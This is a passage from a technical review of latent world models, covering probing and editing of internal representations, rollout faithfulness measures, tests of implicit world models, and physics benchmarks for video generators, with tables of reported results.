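1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square.
2. They adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a different state for that square.
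3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from before the edit.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both predicted moves that are illegal on the edited board and legal moves that are missing. The edit worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

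Linear probes had failed on this network, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". Adding a single vector at each layer was then enough to change the network's representation of a square, and left an average of 0.10 errors.

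Late in the game, the network often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these endgames, with 0.112 errors. A successful edit therefore shows that a representation affects the output, but the network may also reach the same answer in other ways.

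Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that all seven learned similar features of the board. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* applies the method to two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores almost as well as non-linear probes did. Shifting the hidden states in the directions the probes found changed the models' predictions correspondingly.

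### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

A board position follows from the list of moves, whereas a robot has to infer some variables from how objects respond to it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulator called PokeWorld to study such variables. A robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object always looks the same, but its mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k differ between episodes. Away from the walls, its velocity v follows

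m dv/dt = F − γmv

F = k d^(3/2)

where F is the contact force, directed away from the finger, and d is how far the finger presses into the object.

Each variable affects a different part of the recording. When the object glides freely, F is zero and its speed falls as e^(−γt), whatever its mass. Over 16 time steps, or 0.8 seconds, it keeps 67 per cent of its speed at the lowest drag in the simulator (γ = 0.5) and 4 per cent at the highest (γ = 4). Mass determines how much a push changes the velocity. Stiffness determines how high the force peaks during contact and how long the peak lasts, but it hardly affects the motion, so camera images contain little information about stiffness.

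The world models are JEPAs trained with SIGReg. A transformer summarises the images and actions so far, and the model uses this summary to predict latent states 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. All the models see the images, but they differ in whether they also receive readings of touch and of the finger's position and velocity, and in whether they have to predict these readings. The readout is the R² of a linear probe on the transformer's summary after 16 steps, measured on new episodes. The table shows results for recordings that include contact, averaged over three training runs.

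| Model | Extra inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | none | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| VF | finger, touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| VXp | none | finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| VXt | none | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| VX | none | finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| VFX | finger, touch | finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
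| Recovery reference | finger, touch | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

VF received every touch reading, yet the probe could not recover stiffness from it. The probe recovered stiffness only from models trained to predict touch. In VFX, reducing the weight of contact frames in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0 lowered the stiffness readout from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00, respectively. Tan and colleagues ran each setting only once.

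The training loss explains this result. Under squared error, storing a variable lowers the loss only if the variable changes the average outcome the model should predict. Stiffness changes the expected force peak but hardly changes future images.

The recovery reference, a recurrent network trained on the raw readings with the true values as labels, shows that the models miss much of the available information about mass. However, it is not an upper limit. On stiffness, a version given only the actions and the object's path, extracted from the images, scored −0.03, while VXt, which also had only images and actions as inputs, scored 0.43. One possible reason is that the images also show the finger, which the object's path leaves out.

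Non-linear probes gave similar results for stiffness, but they are a weak check for information stored non-linearly. They missed information about mass on VF, scoring zero where the linear probe scored 0.21.

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on RH20T, a set of recordings of real robots. They tried to read the force at the robot's wrist on tasks not in the training data.

| Model | Current force | Force 0.4 seconds ahead |
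|---|---|---|
| VF | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| VFX | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| VFX before training | 0.91 | 0.38 |

A probe could recover the force readings from the untrained network. It could no longer do so after VF was trained to predict only latent states, not the sensor readings. VFX kept the readings recoverable but did no better than the untrained network on the current force, so training helped only with the future force. A model that predicted force without receiving it as input scored below zero on both current and future force, unlike in PokeWorld, perhaps because small grey images of a real robot reveal little about force.

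### Predicting further ahead

Training a model to predict further ahead also changes what it stores. An error of 0.1 units per second in an object's velocity shifts its predicted position by 0.005 units after one step, but by up to 0.08 units after 16 steps, which is nearly the object's radius of 0.09. Velocity errors therefore affect the loss much more for distant predictions.

Tan and colleagues tested this with models that received only images and actions:

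| Prediction targets | Position, stronger SIGReg | Velocity, stronger SIGReg | Position, weaker SIGReg | Velocity, weaker SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Next step, predicted three times | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model that predicted the next step three times had the same total loss weight as the model with longer horizons, so the extra weight explains only part of the gain. With the stronger SIGReg weight, the same as in LeWorldModel, a model that predicted only the next step lost even the object's position.

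### Readable variables that forecasts ignore

To test whether forecasts use a variable, Tan and colleagues measured how strongly the forecast changes with it and divided this by how strongly the true outcome changes:

S = (change in forecast per unit of the variable) / (change in true outcome per unit of the variable)

They estimated both slopes by regression, holding the other variables and the starting situation constant. If one more unit of drag shortens the true glide by 0.10 units and the predicted glide by 0.05, the slope ratio S is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the variable as strongly as the true outcome does, 0 means the forecast does not depend on it, and a negative value means the forecast changes in the wrong direction.

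Drag was hard to read from VFX but still affected its forecasts. On free glides, the recovery reference recovered drag almost perfectly from images alone, while the linear probe on VFX did much worse. Yet VFX's predicted glides became shorter with drag at almost the right rate (slope ratio 1.04), although they were too short overall. A latent state could produce this pattern by storing the remaining distance, which depends on both speed and drag, without storing drag separately.

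A latent state can hold a variable that the model uses incorrectly. Tan and colleagues trained a model with extra targets that depend directly on the hidden variables. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of a gliding object's speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ, where γ is the drag coefficient. A linear probe could then read drag from the latent state almost perfectly on glides, but the model predicted longer glides for higher drag, when they should be shorter.

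Further tests compared this model with a baseline and with a model that received the true values of the hidden variables. All three received the object's position and velocity. For mass and stiffness, the slope ratio applies to the difference between the outcomes of two actions, such as pushing the object and leaving it alone, and for drag, it applies to the distance travelled after the finger releases the object.

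| Variable | Measure | Baseline | Extra targets | True values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass | slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness | slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag | slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read from the latent state, but the forecasts changed far less. Stiffness was the exception because the models had to predict the peak force, which depends directly on stiffness.

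To find out why, Tan and colleagues froze the model that had extra targets and trained new output layers to predict the effect of a push. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and 1 is the error from predicting no effect. Output layers trained to match future latent states had an error of 0.34, and supplying the true variables lowered it only to 0.33. Output layers trained directly on the difference the push makes had an error of 0.19. Tan and colleagues conclude that the output layers' training objective limited the forecasts more than the contents of the latent state did.

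The baseline results complicate this conclusion. The same direct training also lowered the baseline's error to 0.19, but its slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the model with extra targets. The error can therefore fall a long way without the model using mass. To forecast the effects of mass correctly, a model seems to need both a latent state that contains mass and a training objective that rewards using it.

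PokeWorld has only two dimensions and three hidden variables, and its models have about five million parameters. Larger models may store more of the physics without special targets.

### Motion in large video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every encoder layer of two such larger models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of videos. One probe had to distinguish possible from impossible events, such as an object vanishing. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, its accuracy jumped from near chance (50 per cent) to 85–95 per cent. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

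The researchers also made videos of a rolling ball with known motion. Probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could decode its direction only from the depth where they could first detect impossible events. Direction is circular, with 359 degrees next to 1 degree, so the probes predicted its sine and cosine instead of the angle.

A physics simulator would use the same motion variables for both tasks. Joseph and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 does too by comparing the parts of the latent space that the two kinds of probe used. The overlap was only 7 to 13 per cent, no more than for random subspaces of the same size. They conclude that the model has separate representations for separate tasks rather than one reusable set of physical variables. But the test is indirect, because a later layer could compute one quantity from the other and store the result in a different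 part of the latent space.

The two abilities depend on some of the same computation. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a video, and Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby parts in the layers where direction emerges.

| Blocked attention | Direction, R² | Impossible events | Recognising objects in still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
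| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The first kind of blocking reduced detection of impossible events almost to chance, but direction could still be read fairly well, so direction alone is not enough to detect these events.

Joseph and colleagues then tried to change the direction of motion stored in the latent state. They trained a probe, removed the part of the latent state it used, trained another probe on the rest, and repeated the process. Changing the part used by a single probe had little effect, but changing the parts used by 20 probes brought the stored direction to within 12 degrees of the target on average, compared with 83 degrees before the edit. Direction is therefore spread over many dimensions, some of which probably hold redundant copies.

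This edit is weaker evidence than the one in Othello-GPT that the model uses what it stores. Joseph and colleagues measured the new direction with a separate probe, trained on different videos, rather than from the model's predictions. They showed that the edit changed the stored direction consistently, but not whether V-JEPA 2 would predict a ball moving the new way.

### DreamerV3's memory

An agent's actions can also show whether it uses the information in its latent state. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched for the smallest part of DreamerV3 that could still store and act on memories. As little as 0.16 per cent of the parameters was enough to keep full performance on a task. Editing these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90 per cent of cases on average.

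This is direct evidence that the agent uses the circuits, because the measure is the agent's behaviour. It does not show that the full network uses only these circuits. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Finding a circuit that is sufficient for one task also does not show how much of the environment state the remaining parameters represent.

A world model can also retain information that the agent no longer acts on. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3-family agents on a series of tasks. The world model still predicted rewards and episode endings on the old tasks, but the actor, which chooses the agent's actions, could no longer perform those tasks.

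### Training on the robot's own sensors

If prediction alone does not make a variable readable, engineers can train the latent state to contain it. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PSG-JEPA, which does this for robots by adding two small networks to LeWorldModel during training. One predicts the robot's recorded joint angles, gripper state, and hand position and orientation from a single latent state. The other predicts how much the joint angles changed between two latent states up to three steps apart. Engineers discard both networks after training, and the finished model computes its latent states from images alone.

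In LeWorldModel, the correlation between the probe's output and the gripper's horizontal rotation was at most 0.11, even when the model was also trained to infer actions. PSG-JEPA raised the correlation to 0.98, which corresponds to a rise in R² from roughly 0.01 to 0.96. Because the rotation was one of PSG-JEPA's training targets, this result confirms that the image contains the rotation and that the encoder can extract it, but not that the encoder would learn it without that target.

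Making a variable readable also did not automatically make the latent state more useful. Yan and colleagues trained a separate planning network, which chooses actions from the present and goal latent states, on each version of the model:

| Extra training | Average correlation for the robot's state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| None (LeWorldModel) | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| State only | 0.93 | 81.3% |
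| Changes in joint angle only | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Both | 0.94 | 95.0% |

Training on the state made the state much easier to read but hardly helped planning. Training on changes hardly made the state easier to read but helped planning much more, probably because this planner has to compute how to get from one latent state to another. With both kinds of training, the success rate of a real two-armed robot on three tasks rose from 60 to 79 per cent.

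Robots record their joint angles automatically, so PSG-JEPA does not need people to annotate images. But joint angles are part of the environment state, so training on them abandons the aim of learning that state from unlabelled observations. An engineer must also know in advance which variables matter and have a sensor for each. A robot's sensors measure its own joints, but usually not the orientation of a cup on the table or the weight of its contents, so this method does not ensure that the latent state will contain them. Predicting touch, as in PokeWorld, stays closer to the original aim, because the targets are future sensor readings and not the hidden variables themselves. An engineer still has to choose a sensor whose readings depend on those variables.

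## Whether imagined trajectories follow the environment

A latent state can contain the right variables and still change incorrectly over time. One PokeWorld model stored an object's drag almost perfectly, yet predicted longer glides for higher drag. Researchers can look for such errors by comparing the latent states in a rollout with those the encoder later computes from real observations. They can also check the model's outputs directly against the environment's rules.

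### The definition of a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start from the map r that leads from an environment state to a latent state. It consists of the observation map followed by the encoder, r(s) = h(g(s)), with earlier frames included where the encoder needs them. A world model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Dynamics equivariance.** f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
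- **State sufficiency.** Different environment states always have different latent states.

The left side of the equation encodes the state and then takes a step in latent space, while the right side takes the step in the environment and then encodes the result. The pendulum's cubic mixture and the transition model described for it earlier together meet both conditions, even though the mixture's coordinates are unrecognisable.

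State sufficiency rules out a collapsed encoder, which would satisfy the equation trivially. It also rules out an encoder that keeps a robot arm's position but drops the television in the background, even though such an encoder can satisfy the equation too. Related definitions in reinforcement learning and causal modelling allow this loss of information, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude it because they want one world model to serve any task that can be defined on the environment state.

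### Latent rollout consistency

To measure violations of the equation, they introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recording and then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. The score compares its prediction ẑ with the latent state z that the encoder computes from the real observations up to that step:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

The calculation finds R² for each latent number across many episodes and averages the results, giving more weight to numbers that vary more. A faithful model scores 100 per cent at every horizon.

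LRC compares a model only with itself, so an encoder can score well by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. With a single frame of input in CartPole, LeWorldModel scored 79 per cent over 10 steps, although its latent state contained no usable velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to decode the true state. Accurate decoding supports state sufficiency but does not prove it.

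A low LRC does not always mean the transitions are bad either. In one simulation, the transitions were exact but the encoder was noisy. LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grew during the rollout, yet decoding stayed accurate and the reward could stay high. A planner that observes the environment again after every action can tolerate such errors better than a long rollout can.

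### Three world models on three simple tasks

In the main study, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on the simulated tasks Reacher, Pendulum and CartPole. Of the three models, only LeWorldModel learns without rewards. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent has to swing a pole up and balance it. The researchers trained one version of each model on camera images and another on the simulator's state variables, with four runs per version. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, designed to reach a wide range of states.

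High rewards did not require accurate rollouts. In two of the table's five CartPole results, the encoder received one image and the true velocities of the cart and pole.

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
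| LeWorldModel | image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward in both versions, although its 30-step predictions from images were nearly useless. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on rewards lets the model learn shortcuts that work for one task. The networks that choose and evaluate actions may also contain predictive information that the transition model lacks.

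LeWorldModel has no such networks, so its planner depends entirely on the rollouts. With images and velocities, its rollouts were far more consistent than TD-MPC2's, but it failed the task. Thirty steps of 0.02 seconds cover only 0.6 seconds, less time than it takes to swing up the pole.

The planner could also cause the failure. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, examine planners that look many steps ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. Scoring a plan by its final predicted state can then make a good model look bad. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps restored performance on Push-T and Two-Room. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this problem by adding up the cost over the whole plan. They also decoded each predicted latent state into physical variables with a network trained on true states,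 which worked better than measuring distances in latent space. The same type of planner succeeded when LeWorldModel received the true state as input, so the planner alone does not explain the failure.

Comparisons between the models need some care because LeWorldModel's training data included random episodes like those in the test data, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 gathered their own data while learning the task. Some test situations may therefore have been unfamiliar to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain their results, however, since the versions trained on true states scored above 95 per cent over 10 steps on the same CartPole test.

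### Why images make prediction harder

Across the three tasks, rollouts from images became inaccurate faster than rollouts from true states, and their error approached that of predicting no change. The models mostly retained positions, with decoding errors of 0 to 7 per cent of the shuffled control's error. Velocity errors were 3 to 22 per cent, and were much larger for image models than for state models. Prediction errors were also larger at higher speeds, where the system changes more between steps.

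If missing velocities caused the problem, supplying them should fix it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore trained new CartPole models whose encoders received the true velocities along with the images. During a rollout, the transition model had to update the velocities itself.

| Model | LRC over 10 steps, images only | LRC over 10 steps, with velocities |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% |
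| TD-MPC2, three frames | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel, three frames | 96.7% | 99.6% |

TD-MPC2 improved greatly but remained well below the 97.4 per cent it reached from true states. LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178. DreamerV3 got worse, and its velocity error fell only from 9.5 to 8.1 per cent. This may be because the true velocity reaches DreamerV3's posterior but not the prior it uses in rollouts.

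Images also present the state in a non-linear form. The experiment with reversible scrambling layers, described earlier, tests this effect separately. Each layer mixes CartPole's five state variables with a fixed matrix, and a non-linear step between layers shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. A single layer is therefore purely linear. LeWorldModel could still control CartPole with one layer, but failed when a second layer introduced the non-linear step. LRC fell together with the reward.

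The corresponding errors in decoded positions were only about 0.5 per cent of the control's error with one layer, slightly above 1 per cent with camera images, and more than 1.5 per cent with two layers. LeWorldModel failed in the last two cases, so control may fail even when the position error looks negligible in a probing study.

These results are consistent with the identifiability theorems, which guarantee recovery only under conditions that CartPole does not meet. Its transitions have no noise, for example, and its variables need not be Gaussian. For state inputs, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used a SIGReg weight of 0.00001, compared with 0.1 in the original LeWorldModel. The lower weight may be too weak to keep the latent states close to the Gaussian distribution that the theory assumes. They name unmet assumptions and implementation details as possible causes of the results.

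They describe their results as "controlled counterexamples" to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They tested three model families on three small, deterministic tasks, so the results cannot show that all latent world models fail in this way. They write in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This claim is better supported for image inputs, because LeWorldModel came close to modelling the dynamics faithfully when it received CartPole's true state. It solved that task with an LRC of 99.9 per cent over 30 steps and a velocity error of 0.7 per cent.

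Researchers usually attribute bad long rollouts to compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as each prediction feeds into the next. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, ask what kind of mistake grows. A kinematic prediction extends the current motion, while a dynamic one accounts for the forces that change it. They measured how far each step of a rollout departs from a formula for purely kinematic motion. When the friction changed, the agent's reward collapsed but this measure stayed flat, so the imagined motion apparently did not respond to the new friction.

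### Testing a model through its outputs

A counterpart to faithfulness compares the futures a model allows after different histories, so it can be used when the model's latent states are inaccessible or hard to compare with the true state. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same futures after both, but if they lead to different states, it should treat at least one future differently.

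Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turn this idea into tests for environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They show that a model can score well on the usual test, which checks only whether its next prediction is legal, without tracking the state of the environment. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full.

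Longer continuations reveal the difference between two boards. If a column has room for three more discs on one board and ten on the other, four moves in that column are legal only on the second. A classic result in computer science, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two different states, provided that the description has no redundant states. Vafa and colleagues use these continuations in two measures:

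- **Compression** takes two histories that lead to the same state. The pair counts as correct only if the model allows the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction** takes two histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the true differences between their continuations that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

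They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, both taken from records of taxi rides, and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". The researchers generated three kinds of route: the shortest path, the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths, and a random walk.

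| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models succeeded by the usual standards. Without detours, at least 96 per cent of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 per cent of the time. But when two routes reached the same corner and had the same destination, the models often allowed different routes onward from there.

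Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. Some streets on the resulting map ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

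In the detour test, randomly chosen legal turns replaced some of a model's own turns, and the model continued from there. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The model trained on random walks still produced 97 per cent valid routes when half of its turns were detours.

The random-walk model failed half of the compression tests but handled detours very well, which complicates the link between compression and reliability. The compression test is strict. It counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1 per cent, so two histories can fail the test because one street has a probability of 1.1 per cent after the first and 0.9 per cent after the second. Poor distinction scores matched poor performance on detours more closely than poor compression scores did.

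Random walks also gave the transformer far more varied turns to learn from. This is consistent with the theory of actions, in which a behaviour policy that always acts the same way leaves the effects of other actions undetermined. However, the random-walk dataset was also about 30 times larger than the shortest-path one, so variety may not be the only cause. In Othello, too, a model trained on random legal games did well on both measures, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves.

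### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a trained model generalises from new examples. They train it further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the environment state, then examine its answers in other situations. A model that organises its predictions around the state should give similar answers for similar states. They call the test an inductive bias probe because it examines the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

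Vafa and colleagues' main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on simple functions of this state, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

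The researchers then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. It returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same method recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true state.

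The comparison may overstate the failure. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The planet's mass is therefore very hard to infer from its positions, although the force is proportional to that mass. The comparison model was given the masses. The transformer might have done better at predicting acceleration, which does not depend on the planet's mass.

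The same method gave weak results for Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer's tendency to treat identical boards alike scored 0.70 with pretraining on games and 0.71 without. Models often treated different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. A model trained to reconstruct the board often placed the wrong pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. Probes had recovered nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, so a network can contain the full state without relying on it when it learns a new task.

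In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed for easily corrected reasons. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector. Neighbouring bins therefore began unrelated, and the model had to learn which positions are close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of position, the network could hardly calculate the distances in Newton's law.

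Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or left the system. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the transformers to correct for their own errors. These transformers predicted better than the versions with bins.

What the network stored depended on how many past positions it received:

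| Past positions | Force, R² of linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, R² of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions give the velocity, and the force then determines the next position, as in Newton's account. With 100 positions, the transformer could fit the whole ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description.

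Under Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition, Kepler's description may be faithful, because an undisturbed planet's ellipse and its place on that ellipse determine its later motion. If a passing star deflected the planet, a model that calculates forces could add the star's pull, while one that continues the old ellipse would predict the wrong path. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to generalise better to new situations, but they did not test this.

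Their reply also leaves part of the original challenge unanswered. They used linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses the state when it learns a new task. The orbits in the reply were also simpler, with one planet at a time, the same sun in every case and one time step instead of two. The force per unit of mass therefore depends only on the planet's position, which the network received as input.

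### Physical accuracy in video generators

Video generators produce images from a text description and usually a starting frame. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude them from their definition of a latent world model, but developers increasingly present them as simulators of the physical world. Researchers can test that claim by measuring the motion in the videos.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each model received either a single frame or up to three seconds from the start of a video and had to generate the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos, as well as their pixels. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 per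 cent means that the generated videos match the real ones as closely as the two recordings match each other. The best model available at the time scored 29.5 per cent, and a model's visual realism was unrelated to its score.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audits this benchmark and reports that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these faults and the scoring considerably changed the ranking of six newer models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. Small differences between models on the original benchmark are therefore unreliable.

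Comparing a generated video with one real recording can also penalise a different but physically possible outcome. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by checking relations between two objects in the same video. For example, two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time, whatever the camera's position or frame rate. If the times are t₁ and t₂, the score is

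S = 1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

The score is 1 if the two blocks take equal times and 0.5 if one takes three times as long as the other. Other tests use different relations, such as that the ratio of two pendulums' periods should equal the square root of the ratio of their lengths. Six recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, had overall scores below 0.5, although they scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Larger versions of the same model were no more consistent. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks and likewise found a gap between how smooth and coherent the videos were and how well they did on physical measurements.

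A plausible video may still show the wrong physical conditions. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators by giving them a starting image and a description that stated the gravity, friction or initial speed. It estimated the value implied by the generated motion by simulating the scene with many different values and choosing the best match. On videos with correct physics, the method recovered gravity to within 3.6 per cent, friction to within 1.4 per cent and speed to within 1.1 per cent. The generators' lowest errors were more than ten times larger.

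The stated gravity had almost no influence on the motion. Its rank correlation with the gravity recovered from the motion was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. In one example, the description specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, but the objects fell as if it were 11.8. The PokeWorld forecasts similarly barely changed with mass, but here the value was given in words. The models may have not used the number or failed to connect it with motion, so the error does not show that they lack a model of ordinary gravity on Earth.

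Li and colleagues also tested pairs of conditions that lead to different outcomes, such as a fast book that tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one that leaves it standing. The best generator got both outcomes right in only 42 per cent of the pairs that could be judged. MiniMax-H3 was correct in almost 70 per cent of single cases close to the point where the outcome changes, but in at most 23 per cent of pairs. Models can thus often produce the more familiar outcome without responding to the condition that decides it.

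Li and colleagues reduced the errors by training a generator further on 72,000 simulated videos in which gravity, friction and speed varied in a controlled way. The motion in its videos then matched the stated values more closely, even for kinds of interaction absent from this training. Adding a component that encodes the numbers directly, instead of relying on text alone, further reduced the errors for all three quantities.

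## What a planning agent needs from its latent state

A planner uses rollouts to compare actions, so an error in a rollout matters only if it makes a worse action look better. A robot can plan well even if it misjudges the colour of every wall, but a small error in its estimated distance from a staircase can ruin the plan. How much of the environment state a planner must recover depends on which errors change its choices and how many tasks it has to plan for.

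### Errors build up over a rollout

Because each prediction in a rollout builds on the last, early errors persist while later steps add their own. If every step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds a new error ε, the total after H steps is

e_H = ε (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(H−1))

| System | λ | Error after 20 steps, if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart that drifts back to the centre, s′ = 0.9s + 0.5a | 0.9 | 0.009 |
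| System that neither shrinks nor amplifies errors | 1 | 0.020 |
| Pendulum balanced upright | 1.158 | 0.113 |

The last row uses the pendulum equations from the first section. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the rod further from the vertical, so an error in the direction of the fall grows by about 16 per cent per step. At 20 frames per second, adding an error of 0.001 radians at each step produces a total error of more than 6 degrees within a second.

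You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, give a version for several variables, assuming a linear transition model with matrix A:

‖e_H‖ ≤ G_H (δ₀ + L r)

G_H = ‖I‖ + ‖A‖ + … + ‖A^(H−1)‖

Here δ₀ is the one-step error on states like those in the training data, r is the farthest the rollout gets from those states, and L is the rate at which the one-step error grows with distance from them. Errors can grow for a while even in a system where they all eventually die out. For example, if each step multiplies position and velocity by 0.9 and then adds the old velocity to the position, an error of 0.1 in the velocity causes a position error that peaks at 0.39 after about ten steps and then fades.

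### Model exploitation

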